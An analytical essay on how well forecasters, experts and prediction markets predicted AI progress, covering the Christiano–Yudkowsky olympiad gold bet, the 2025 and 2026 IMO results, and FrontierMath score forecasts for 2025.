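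The individual forecasters failed to beat either rule. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and both rules do well on such questions. On a question about a rare event, for example, the no-change rule gives 0% and a careful forecaster might give 3%. If the event doesn't happen, the rule's Brier score is 0 and the forecaster's is 0.0009, so the rule scores slightly better. Someone who forecasts well but never gives exactly 0% will score worse than the rule on many such questions.

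Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to lift a forecaster from the 50th to the 84th percentile. The institute found weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat trend extrapolation.

The rules give very different results on MATH, where progress came in jumps. After Minerva, the no-change rule would have predicted 50.3% for 2024, more than 44 points below the 94.8% that Metaculus recorded. A straight line at the 2.9 points a month that Steinhardt had calculated would have reached 100% by the end of 2023. Capped there, it misses by 5 points, whereas the experts' median of 80% misses by 15. That good result for trend extrapolation depends heavily on the starting date, because on 29 June 2022, the day before Minerva appeared, the trend was almost flat and the same rule would have predicted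 a score near 7%.

On olympiad gold, the no-change rule would have said that AI was not going to win. Even the superforecasters' 2.3% was better than that.

### Are superforecasters bad at AI?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that machine-learning researchers improved their calibration by the second year of Steinhardt's experiment, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. It counts Hypermind's contestants as superforecasters, which seems looser than the tournament's use of the term.

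There are good reasons to expect that the skill won't carry over. According to *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on automated forecasting, superforecasting ability in one domain doesn't necessarily transfer to others. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical and economic questions that resolved quickly, and Hadshar notes that evidence for their accuracy on technical subjects or unprecedented events is limited.

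How strong is the evidence from the tournament itself? A calibrated forecaster should find the outcome in the top tenth of the distribution one time in ten, so no single figure in the table is damning except perhaps the 2.3%. To judge several together, multiply the probabilities and call the product c. If a forecaster is calibrated and three questions are independent, the chance of a product of c or less is

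c × (1 + L + L²/2), where L = −ln c.

For the superforecasters' MATH, MMLU and QuALITY forecasts, c is 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 ≈ 0.00135, and the formula gives 4%. For the experts, c is 0.0233 and the formula gives 28%. These calculations treat each group as a single forecaster. If both groups were calibrated, the superforecasters' results would be fairly surprising, but the experts' would not.

The three questions are far from independent, however, because all of them measure language models, and a better general-purpose model usually improves all three scores. If the questions were so closely related that they amounted to one, the superforecasters would have a single result in roughly the top 12% of their distribution, which happens to a calibrated forecaster about one time in eight. The actual probability of such a result for a calibrated forecaster is somewhere between 4% and 12%, which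 is low enough to suggest poor calibration but not to establish it.

Adding olympiad gold to the calculation, again as if the questions were independent, gives 0.8% for the superforecasters and 13% for the experts. This is less fair than it looks, because the olympiad question could resolve by 2025 only if AI won early, while the three benchmark questions had a fixed date and would have resolved whatever happened. Suppose a calibrated crowd gives each of ten milestones a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and one arrives. Someone who scores only the resolved questions will leave out the nine that are still open, find a single 10% forecast for an event that happened, and conclude that the crowd was too sceptical.

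The institute's summary of its AI posts says that the forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 had already proved inaccurate. *Language models surprised us*, a blog post on Planned Obsolescence, reports that both experts and superforecasters expected the most expensive run in 2030 to cost only about $100–180 million. Its author thought a run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. According to a commenter on the post, the experts started much higher and came down after discussion, while the superforecasters moved up slightly. If the author was right, discussion made the experts' forecast less accurate.

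This also counts against a simple contrast between experts who understand AI and generalists who don't. Planned Obsolescence describes a mid-2022 survey in which machine-learning experts expected AI to need years before it could write an essay for a high-school history class. Models could do it within months. In 2022, Steinhardt's impression was that experts underestimated benchmark progress even more than the forecasters did, but he reversed this view a year later. He suggested two reasons: experts who register formal forecasts may be better than average, and they may think harder about a written distribution with a small prize attached than about a casual remark.

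Superforecasters do not always expect the slowest progress. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes the institute's later finding that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat top human forecasters on a standard test by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in publicizing this finding, but the figures are the institute's. Forecasters also sometimes overestimate progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that another group expected a score of 88% on a coding benchmark in 2025, and the result was 81%.

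The results better support the narrower claim that superforecasters leaned towards slow technological change in 2022, and that this reduced their accuracy on AI more than it reduced the experts'. This doesn't show that the experts were right about the larger risks, because tournament participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about existential risk.

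The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. Others cover computer research spending, the software industry's share of the American economy and the date of the first advanced AI. These questions measure more than test scores, but rapid AI progress could affect several of the outcomes at once, so they will provide fewer independent tests than there are questions.

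## Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021, seven months before the tournament began, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how soon an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano expected AI to advance fairly smoothly, and Yudkowsky expected more sudden changes. Christiano (2022) recorded both forecasts for the 2022 to 2025 contests in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave gold a probability of 8%, close to the 8.6% that the tournament's experts gave later and well above the superforecasters' 2.3%. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%, though he also thought it unlikely.

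Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the four contests. Yudkowsky didn't state a number for this. To avoid arguing afterwards about which problem was hardest, Christiano set a rule that it would normally be problem 6, the last one on the second day. It would instead be problem 3 if problem 6 was about geometry, or if problem 3 was about combinatorics (roughly, counting and arranging things) and problem 6 was about algebra.

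Yudkowsky and Christiano were forecasting slightly different events. Both had started from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed test that requires developers to open-source their AI before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky called this requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and forecast only that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano's forecast was about an AI winning gold at a contest held after it was built.

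### Problems that are hard for people but easy for machines

Christiano at first thought that gold was much more than five years away. He raised his probability within a week, after looking up old problems and medal thresholds. Some problems that most teenagers cannot solve are nearly mechanical for software, including most geometry problems and three-variable inequalities. Over four contests, an AI could get a favorable exam in a year when 28 points were enough for gold. The hardest problems seemed much further out of reach.

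A reader who had served on the jury of a Romanian contest thought Christiano still underestimated the difference between the two milestones. The five easiest problems at the 2015 olympiad were two geometry problems, an easy combinatorics problem, an equation in whole numbers and an equation whose unknown is a function. A specialised program might solve all five, scoring 35 points, without coming close to solving the sixth.

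Another reader made the opposite objection, that the "hardest" problem might be easier than gold. Problem 3 of the 2005 contest, for example, has a one-line proof for a computer with the right tool. Christiano largely accepted this. He guessed a 10% chance that a three-variable inequality would appear in the hardest slot at one of the four contests, and a 50% chance that an AI would then solve it if someone made a serious attempt. Multiplying these gives 5%, more than the 4% he had given all routes to success combined. He left his forecast unchanged, but said that people could fairly count it against him if an AI succeeded this way.

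### What the bet could show about sudden progress

Christiano wrote in advance that if an AI won gold, he would raise his probability of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape the world economy) by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. He would also raise his probability of a *hard takeoff*, a very abrupt rise in AI capabilities, from 30% to 50%. He reasoned that an early gold would suggest that engineering effort limits progress more than the slow growth of models does.

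By the martingale condition, failure should have moved him slightly the other way. With an 8% chance of gold, the 2040 figure should fall to 23.7% if no AI wins, because

0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × 23.7% ≈ 25%.

Christiano also worked out how much credit each man should get. Yudkowsky's forecast for gold (taken as exactly 16%) was twice Christiano's 8%, so if an AI won gold, someone who had trusted them equally would then give Yudkowsky twice the weight. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. A reader objected that one question that neither man had thought much about could not justify doubling anyone's weight, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano agreed that the doubling was unreasonable as advice and moved it to a footnote.

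The bet was also a poor test of whether AI advances smoothly. Christiano expected continuous progress mainly in crowded fields, and few people had invested in automated theorem proving. There was no trend in olympiad scores to extrapolate. Yudkowsky pointed out that they had settled on this bet only after he listed several things he thought more likely under Christiano's view than his own, such as a $10 trillion training run. They had looked for other clear disagreements that would resolve in time and found none.

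### Silver in 2024

In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that two of its systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had reached silver-medal standard at that year's contest. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points (Google DeepMind, 2025), one point short of the gold threshold of 29 given by one Manifold trader. AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, solved problems 1, 2 and 6. AlphaGeometry 2, a specialised geometry program, solved problem 4.

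Almost no human contestants solved problem 6. Epoch AI describes AlphaProof's solution as a long, tedious case analysis, unlike any of the seven solutions in the organisers' marking guide. AlphaProof solved neither problem 3 nor problem 5, both combinatorics problems that seemed to require an original idea.

In 2024, problem 3 was about combinatorics and problem 6 about algebra, so under Christiano's rule the "hardest problem" was problem 3, which AlphaProof had not solved. If he had simply named problem 6, an AI would have solved his "hardest problem" that year, but too slowly to count. AlphaProof took up to three days on some problems.

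The silver medal didn't contradict Christiano's forecast. He had given "bronze or silver" about a 20% chance and said that it would not change his wider views. In 2025 he said that the solved problems matched well with what he had expected machines to manage, and that solving such a set would be enough for gold in 10–20% of years.

### The market on the bet

Soon after Christiano published the forecasts, a reader opened the large Manifold market that would resolve according to his or Yudkowsky's verdict. Early on, one trader pushed the price from 58% to 40% and called the bet a steal, but complained that it would tie up his mana for years. The lower price was still two and a half times Yudkowsky's forecast.

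The Manifold page links two large rises to the silver medal. A news article about the result, later retracted, came with a rise of 20 percentage points, and Google DeepMind's own announcement with a rise of 30. A trader's comment about testing OpenAI's o3-mini model on the 2024 problems came with a further 7. The surviving comments and copies give these prices:

| Date | Price of YES | What traders were discussing |
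|---|---|---|
| Early in the market's life | 58%, then 40% | The bet itself |
| Autumn 2024 | about 70% | AlphaProof and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 |
| About January 2025 | 81–85% | OpenAI's newer reasoning model o3 |
| Spring 2025 | 82% | Weak proofs by language models |
| 12 July 2025 | 45% | Christiano's detailed conditions |
| Just after OpenAI's announcement | 93% | Whether the result counted |

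If the chance of a first gold had been the same at each contest and no relevant news had come out, Christiano's 8% would have fallen to about 2% by July 2025 and Yudkowsky's 16% to about 4%. The market was at 45%, so traders had clearly treated the silver medal and the reasoning models as strong evidence.

The price was much lower in July than in spring, and traders had given several reasons for doubt. In January, one noted on Manifold that there had been no news since the previous July about AlphaProof, the original reason for optimism. He thought that o3 didn't justify a further rise, and another trader added that such models had trouble writing rigorous proofs. By early April, commenters on Manifold were citing a study in which leading language models scored under 5% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, a proof contest that helps select the American team. Others worried that the organisers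 would choose problems that are hard for machines, or that no laboratory would spend heavily on the contest.

Uncertainty about how Christiano and Yudkowsky would rule was another reason, but it probably can't explain the whole difference. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* asked only about the 2025 contest and had its own explicit rules. It stood at 65% on 20 September 2024, and a later copy of the page shows 77% on 31 January 2025. Undated copies show 52% and 43% with far more traders, so the probability in this market, which did not depend on the two men's verdict, was also much lower at some point after January.

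The bet market moved a lot for a question that started near 40%. The squared changes between the prices in the table, from 40% to the final 100%, add up to about 0.49, while the expected total for a rational forecaster who starts at 40% is 0.24. However, a rational forecaster could easily produce twice the expected movement on a single question.

### Time limits, attempts and contamination

Traders spent much of this time arguing about what would count. In January 2025, one of them proposed testing o3-mini on the 2024 problems and resolving the market early if the model won gold. Christiano ruled this out in a Manifold comment, saying he would now count only a result on the 2025 contest by an AI built before it.

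Manifold opened a second version of the market in its cash-convertible currency, but cancelled it on 9 December 2024 because the criteria were too loose for real prizes. According to a reply to a trader on the Manifold page, the company had launched this version "in haste" with criteria that weren't good enough.

Christiano eventually wrote detailed conditions, which *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) lists among that month's news. A company could use ordinary prose or a formal language, and could mark its own solutions if the marks looked defensible. Only complete solutions counted, so an AI couldn't reach gold through partial credit. An AI writing in prose could generate many candidate proofs for each problem but had to choose one to submit.

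The AI had to finish each day's three problems in 4.5 hours. Companies might report times only for the problems their system solved, so Christiano planned to assume that the system had divided its time equally among the problems it had not yet solved. Suppose a system solves problem 4 almost instantly, then solves one of the day's other two problems and fails on the last. Those two would get 2.25 hours each, so the solved one would count if it took 2 hours but not if it took 3.

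A company also couldn't make a hundred full-length attempts and report the best one, but it could split its computing power among a hundred approaches if an automatic rule chose between them. Separate companies could each make an attempt, and one success would be enough. If ten companies each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one gold would be 65%.

*Contamination*, in which a model has seen the test problems or their solutions during training, was harder to rule out. Solutions to olympiad problems appear online almost immediately. One trader on Manifold expected that by December 2025 models would easily win gold on that year's exam because they had trained on it. The trader also expected that a company would then claim to have filtered the problems out of its training data. The market was to resolve YES if either Christiano or Yudkowsky accepted such a claim.

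Christiano answered that he would trust a company that made its attempt within a week of the contest, unless there was a clear sign that it had adjusted its system after failing. He would become more suspicious the longer the company waited. He also hoped that Yudkowsky would accept the contest as the deadline. He said his original forecast would have been about 10% instead of 8% if the question had covered attempts on the 2025 exam through the end of the year.

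### Gold without problem 6

Days before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI published an essay with one author's forecasts. He gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google released its results, expecting it to solve problems laboriously, as it had in 2024. He gave a 60% chance that at least one general-purpose language model would solve three problems, but only a 5% chance that one would solve problem 3 or problem 6, or find a qualitatively creative solution to any problem.

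On 19 July, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had scored 35 out of 42. Two days later, Google announced that a version of its Gemini model had also reached gold. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), both models solved the same five problems, just enough for gold. Solving five of the six problems requires solving problem 3 or problem 6, so the earlier essay had given this result a chance of at most 5%. It correctly predicted that an AI would probably win gold, but was wrong about the type of AI.

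The contest's organisers confirmed Google DeepMind's result, and the company reports that the coordinators marked its solutions by the same criteria as students' solutions. SpaceDaily quotes the organisers as calling the proofs "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". OpenAI chose its own graders, three former medallists who independently marked each proof.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company had waited because the olympiad's board wanted the students to be recognized first. Simon Willison, a software developer who quotes this remark on his blog, considers Google's result much more impressive than its silver a year earlier. A single model worked within the contest's time limit, and nobody had to translate the problems into a formal language for it.

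The bet market rose to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. One reader of Christiano's post thought the result didn't yet meet the bet's standards, but Christiano soon confirmed that it did, and the market resolved YES. The difference between "before the contest" and "by the end of 2025" didn't affect the outcome.

Yudkowsky's forecast on gold was better than Christiano's, with a Brier score of 0.71 compared with 0.85, though both scores are poor. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. His rule for choosing that problem picked problem 6 in 2025 because it was about combinatorics, and neither Google's nor OpenAI's model solved it. His forecast scores well, at 0.0016, but there is no forecast from Yudkowsky to compare it with.

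Christiano thought his 8% forecast was too low partly because people tend to overestimate how difficult tasks in their own field are, and partly because he wanted to stay consistent with his first reaction. He did not mainly blame a misjudgement of AI progress. In comments on Manifold before the contest, he said that public progress in mathematics over four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, which was fast but within his range.

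How AI reached gold was a bigger surprise. Christiano had mainly worried that a traditional theorem prover would win in a year with a low threshold. He had thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems, and in 2025 language models still couldn't solve problem 6. But general-purpose models writing in ordinary prose scored the 35 points that the Romanian juror had imagined a specialised program would score.

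The result gives some support to Yudkowsky's view of sudden progress, as Christiano had said it would. But AI systems had won silver a year earlier, missing the gold threshold by one point. Epoch AI argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved. If so, the date of the first gold partly depended on that year's choice of problems. With a harder problem 3, the same models might have scored 28 points and missed gold, and Christiano would have won the bet.

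### Why an open-source gold was still a forecast

On 8 March 2021, Metaculus had opened its own question about when an AI would win olympiad gold. The question came to specify an open-source AI, which must take the most recent olympiad exam. The gold medals of July 2025 did not settle it, because neither company had published its model. In its announcement, which Willison quotes, OpenAI described its model as an experimental research model and said it had no plans to release anything with that mathematical ability for several months.

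The median date hardly moved:

- 8 October 2024: July 2026, with quartiles of March 2025 and October 2028.
- 25 March 2025: some time in 2026, with quartiles in 2025 and 2028 (Metaculus showed only years in that copy).
- 4 July 2025, two weeks before the gold announcements: 21 June 2026.
- 15 October 2025: 15 August 2026, with quartiles of 26 June 2025 and 21 March 2028.

The median was therefore about eight weeks later in October than in early July, although AI had won gold in between. A closed model's success was a reason to move the date earlier, because it suggested that open developers might soon follow, but the 2025 contest had also passed without an open-source gold, which was a reason to move it later. The August date falls just after the July 2026 contest, the next chance for an open model to try a new exam.

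In October, the lower quartile of the community forecast was 26 June 2025, a date that had passed almost four months earlier without settling the question. *What place will the United States get at the 2022 International Mathematical* (stanulamstan, 2021), a Metaculus question about the human contest, shows this forecast in its list of related questions. Some forecasters may have thought that an earlier result would eventually qualify, but more likely, many of the forecasts were out of date.

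Automatic withdrawal after a tenth of the question's lifetime does little to remove old forecasts here, because the question stays open until 2100. A forecast from the opening day in 2021 would not expire until early 2029. Recency weighting gives the newest 15 of the 296 forecasts about 37% of the total weight, but older forecasts still have most of it.

If the probability is spread evenly between the published quartiles, about 32% of it falls before 15 October 2025. Removing that part and rescaling the rest to 100% moves the median from August 2026 to about August 2027. Readers who took the displayed date at face value may therefore have expected the result sooner than the forecasters' remaining probabilities implied. But active forecasters who had considered the July results might have chosen an earlier date.

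### Public models and the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize

Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* concerns models that the public can use, which is an easier condition to meet than being open-source. A company's chatbot can be publicly available even if the company keeps the model's parameters secret. One copy of the question from 2025 shows a median of 21 November 2025 from only 15 forecasters, with quartiles of 21 June 2025 and 25 August 2026.

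Manifold traders thought in 2025 that even requiring a model to be publicly available made gold much less likely. On 4 July, Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* stood at 12%. Eight days later, the bet market, which also allowed unpublished systems, stood at 45%. If the same people had set both prices on the same day, they would have expected a published model to win gold in only about a quarter of the cases in which any AI did. Their caution was justified, as the similar market on publicly accessible systems resolved NO on 29 July.

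The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, which the trading firm XTX Markets launched in November 2023, has the strictest conditions. According to the AIMO Prize page, its $5 million grand prize will go to an AI that performs at the gold standard in a competition the organisers have approved. The AI must read the problems in the same form as human contestants and write solutions that people can read and mark. Its developers must also have followed the prize's rules on public sharing before receiving the award.

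AlphaProof's 2024 performance would have failed several of these conditions even if it had scored the one additional point needed for gold. People had translated the problems for it, its proofs were in Lean, and Google had not shared the system. No company that kept its model secret could win, however high its score. In spring 2025, a trader on Manifold observed that the open-source efforts in the prize's second round still fell short of the best private systems, on problems a level below the olympiad's.

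In a copy from 4 July 2025, the community forecast for Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) was 17% for 2025, 32% for 2026, 23.8% for 2027 and 35.8% for 2028 or later. These add up to 108.6% because each option has a separate community prediction. Rescaled to 100%, they give about a 45% chance that someone would win the prize by the end of 2026, so the median falls in 2027.

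The same copy lists the other two Metaculus questions, with medians of 10 January 2026 for a publicly available language model and 21 June 2026 for an open-source AI. As expected, the forecasts get later as the conditions on sharing get stricter. Even forecasters who agreed in July 2025 about how good AI was could therefore give different dates for olympiad gold, depending on which conditions the question set.

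Polymarket, a prediction market that uses real money, provides a more extreme example. According to the opening of its 2025 question, the market would resolve YES if "any AI" won olympiad gold by the end of the year. But the criteria required one of two named sources, the IMO Grand Challenge or the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, to show that an AI had won its challenge or prize, so the results that made headlines in July did not count. In the final trades recorded by Struct, a site that tracks such markets, YES shares sold for 0.1 cents, a probability of about 0.1%. The market had attracted 929 traders and $1 million in volume.

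The following table gives the latest dated figure or outcome for each version of the question.

| What has to happen | Must outsiders have access? | Latest dated figure or outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI built before the contest wins gold by 2025 | No | YES in July 2025 |
| A system accessible before the 2025 contest wins gold | Yes, at least some outsiders | NO on 29 July 2025 |
| A publicly available language model wins gold | Yes | Median of 10 January 2026, as of 4 July 2025 |
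| An open-source AI wins gold | Yes, to the model itself | Median of 15 August 2026, as of 15 October 2025 |
| An AI wins the $5 million grand prize | Yes, under the prize's sharing rules | About 45% by the end of 2026, as of 4 July 2025 |
| The Grand Challenge or the prize recognises a winner by the end of 2025 | Yes | About 0.1% in the final trades |

Polymarket opened a similar question for 2026. Orrery's *The market moved* shows it at 73 cents on 18 May 2026, with the Grand Challenge again as the source. The page lists a trading volume of zero, so the price may not reflect much betting. If it does, traders expected either that the challenge would recognise a winner within months or that Polymarket would interpret its criteria more generously than before.

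### Perfect scores in 2026

The 2026 contest took place in Shanghai in July. Huawei and Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, were the first AI developers to announce their scores, and both claimed full marks. Only seven of the 666 human contestants earned full marks, according to an AFP report on NDTV. In 2025, five people but no AI earned perfect scores.

Xiaohongshu said that no large language model had previously achieved a perfect score under the olympiad's "official judging process", which implies that the organisers' graders had marked its solutions. The version of the report in The Standard, *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, attributes this statement to the company rather than the organisers, so it is weaker evidence than a published list of certified results would be. Huawei's score also comes from a company announcement.

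Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports that several AI systems scored 42 out of 42 at the 2026 contest, but does not name the graders. In January, its author had given about an 80% chance that AI would solve the contest's hardest problem, and in August she judged that it had done so decisively. A perfect score requires solving both problems 3 and 6, so it would meet Christiano's criterion whichever problem his rule picked as the hardest. His 4% forecast covered only contests up to 2025, so the 2026 result does not count against it.

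## FrontierMath in 2025

The olympiad takes place once a year, but developers can run FrontierMath on a new model at any time. In late November 2024, the best models had solved 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new reasoning model, o3, had scored about 25%. By then, several groups were forecasting the best score at the end of 2025, including volunteers in AI Digest's survey, which had opened three weeks earlier. The volunteers' median forecast was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. In February 2025, forecasters answering much the same question on Metaculus and Manifold had expected a far higher score.

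### What OpenAI's 25% measured

OpenAI reported about 8% for o3 under one setting and 25% under another that probably used much more computing power. The survey's rules excluded any AI that cost more to run than paying a person to do the task equally well. Lifland, who decided how the survey's questions resolved, therefore had to estimate how much of the 25% would count.

He explained his reasoning in a comment on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, which used the survey's rules. He guessed that o3 cost $7 per problem at a score of 8% and $1,200 at 25%, and that people would cost $200 and $1,000. Let x be the number of percentage points above 8%, and suppose that the logarithm of the cost rises in a straight line with the score. Then

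- for o3, log₁₀(cost) = 0.85 + 0.131x,
- for people, log₁₀(cost) = 2.30 + 0.041x.

The two costs are equal at x ≈ 16, which corresponds to a score of 24%. His first guess, based on a much higher cost for o3, was 16%. The survey then gave respondents 24% as the state of the art, with a note that this was unconfirmed.

When Epoch AI ran its own tests of o3, the best score was 18.7%, below OpenAI's 25%. One likely reason for the gap is that the problems differed. OpenAI used a November 2024 version with 180 problems, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, while Epoch AI used 290 private problems from the completed set. If the 180 were a random sample, a score of 25% would have a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, so chance could explain part of the gap. The later problems may also have been harder. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* shows how much the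 selection of problems can affect a score. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 19% on the full benchmark, but its results on the problems from a contest for human teams implied about 37%, even after an adjustment for difficulty tiers.

The two organisations also used different *scaffolds*, the software that gives a model its tools and limits. A laboratory can let a model make many attempts and choose between them, which takes more computing power. A limit on the length of the model's work may also affect the score. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), GPT-5 scored 25% with the usual limit and 29% with a limit ten times as high. But it had reached the usual limit on only 3% of the problems, so some of that gain was probably luck.

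Manifold traders argued about a similar case. OpenAI had reported 32% for its o3-mini model, which one trader said was more than double Epoch AI's figure. He compared this to taking a school exam ten times and throwing out the nine worst scores. Another replied that a system may fairly compare its own attempts as long as it doesn't see the right answers. This seems correct, because the system could do the same on a problem whose answer nobody knows. Still, a forecaster needs the starting and final scores to come from the same kind of test, and the survey gave respondents a starting score based on OpenAI's figures but took the final score from Epoch AI.

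The rules of each market determined whether the 32% counted. Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >30% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* accepted any credible report of a fully automated method, including a blog post. The markets that followed the survey's rules depended on AI Digest's judgement.

### Who answered the survey

The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they promoted it on Twitter, through their mailing list and among people they knew. A few well-known AI researchers shared their forecasts publicly, which may have brought in some of their followers. Of the 421 respondents, 353 answered the FrontierMath question.

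About 73% of respondents said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but only about 15% had more than five years of it. Nine in ten expected that by 2040 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030, the survey's median date, also tended to forecast higher FrontierMath scores. Epoch AI points out that the two forecasts needn't go together, because someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but doubt that they measure progress towards human-level AI. Whether they do is a major point of disagreement between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away.

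Neither camp was clearly more accurate. Across the survey's five benchmarks, people with later dates scored an average of 0.059 and people with earlier dates −0.014, on a leaderboard where scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the two camps were equally accurate, a difference at least this large would appear by chance 39% of the time.

### A correct median from two wrong ones

The median of 40% combined forecasts made before and after the o3 announcement. According to Epoch AI, the earlier group's median was about 30 points below the result and the later group's was about 10 points above it, or roughly 10% and 50%. o3 had therefore passed the earlier group's median forecast for the end of 2025 before 2025 began.

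Suppose the FrontierMath forecasts were split like the survey's final ranking, with 138 from before the announcement and 275 from after it, and that 130 of the early forecasts were below 40%. For the overall median to be 40%, about 76 of the later forecasts must also have been below 40%. The survey's headline figure of 40% would then be at only about the 28th percentile of the later forecasts.

The near-perfect median depended on the survey's dates. It would have been about 10% if the survey had closed the day before OpenAI's announcement, and about 50% if it had opened the day after. Recency weighting would also have made the result less accurate. Metaculus's formula gives the oldest 138 of 413 forecasts about 0.01% of the total weight, so the aggregate would have been close to the later group's 50%.

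A median works well when people interpret the same evidence differently. But many of the early forecasters would presumably have changed their answers if asked again in January, so the 40% was probably never what the group as a whole believed.

The later group's forecast was better than its 10-point miss suggests, because its members had been given a starting score of 24%. They expected that score to rise by 26 points, roughly doubling. If they had started from Epoch AI's 18.7%, their median would have been about 39% with the same proportional growth, or about 45% with the same 26-point gain. At least half of their error may therefore have come from the change of test rather than from a poor forecast of progress.

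Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, was one of the early forecasters and gave her answers on 13 December 2024. She overestimated progress on all five benchmarks except FrontierMath but still finished third in the survey. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project placed 8th among the 138 early forecasters but 41st overall, according to the project. Both rankings cover the whole survey, so they are weak evidence of skill on FrontierMath alone.

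### Why some people expected more

The analyst writing for Epoch AI had also been too optimistic. In May 2025 he expected the best score to be clearly above 50% by the end of the year, and he later said a forecast of 75% had not been unreasonable. Tiers 1 and 2 contain three-quarters of the problems, so a model that could solve both tiers would score around 75%.

He now thinks he took the difficulty tiers too literally. A model can sometimes use an informal argument to guess the answer to a problem that requires specialist knowledge, yet fail to solve an easier one. He also thinks he reacted too strongly to o3. Its jump from 2% to about 25% came within two months of the benchmark's release, when forecasters had very few earlier scores from which to judge whether to expect more jumps of that size.

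Respondents could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Of the 132 valid ranges for FrontierMath, 101 (76.5%) contained it. That share is close to 80%, but it is weak evidence of good calibration because all 132 ranges were about the same event, which makes them closer to one observation than to 132. If the best score had been 15% or 85%, a large majority might have missed.

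### Too high in February, too low in October

Metaculus opened its version of the survey question, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), on 4 December 2024. An early, undated copy of the page shows a forecast of 14% from five people. By 22 February 2025, the median was 65.7%, with quartiles of 52.0% and 78.5%. If the forecast distribution was roughly bell-shaped, the eventual result was at about its 10th percentile.

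That median came from only 15 people, but the small crowd can't be the whole explanation, because Manifold traders were also too optimistic. Manifold had to replace its original market after o3, since almost all the probability was in the top band, which covered every score from 30% to 100%. A version with real prizes used narrower bands, and its prices on 12 February implied a median of about 56%.

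The following table gives the main forecasts from 2025, with the date of each copy.

| Date of copy | Source | Forecast of the best score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 January | Manifold, original bands | 89% chance of 30% or more |
| 12 February | Manifold, real prizes | 59% chance of 50% or more, 12% chance of 40–45% |
| 22 February | Metaculus | Median of 65.7% |
| 29 October | Manifold, play money | 57% chance of under 35%, 9% chance of 40–45% |
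| Undated, last estimate | Metaculus | 42.4% |

Manifold traders gave the correct band, 40–45%, only a 12% chance in February and a 9% chance in October. They expected too high a score in February and too low a score in October. Their October caution was understandable, because only nine weeks remained and Epoch AI's best single run had scored 29%. They still gave a 27% chance to scores of 40% or more.

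Manifold settled the real-prize market at the February prices because it was closing down its cash-convertible currency, so traders earned nothing extra for being right about December. A trader who had bought the 40–45% band received 12% of the full payout.

Metaculus's last estimate, 42.4% from 22 forecasters, was very close to the result. But the estimate is undated, which makes it weak evidence of foresight, because traders elsewhere could tell roughly what the score would be before the year ended. On 12 July, traders in Manifold's *Top FrontierMath score in 2025?* gave a 56% chance to a score between 40% and 74%, 27% to lower scores and 17% to higher ones. By 13 December, they gave the 40% to 74% band a 98% chance.

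The December copy also showed an "expected" score of 57.2%, more than 16 points above the result. Manifold probably calculated this average as if the score would fall in the middle of the 40–74% band, which is 57%, though traders may have known it would be near the bottom.

### The question about 85%

The Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* attracted 293 forecasters and resolved No. Its page lists a recent "result of 49%" as a reason to raise the forecast. This figure matches the share of problems that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent solved at least once in 16 attempts. The agent solved 27% in a single attempt, so anyone who read the 49% as a single-attempt score overestimated its performance by 22 points.

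Another market, Manifold's *Before what year will AI achieve 85% or higher score*, still gave a 6% chance on 16 December 2025 that AI would reach 85% by the end of the year. It had only nine traders, and correcting the probability would have earned them very little.

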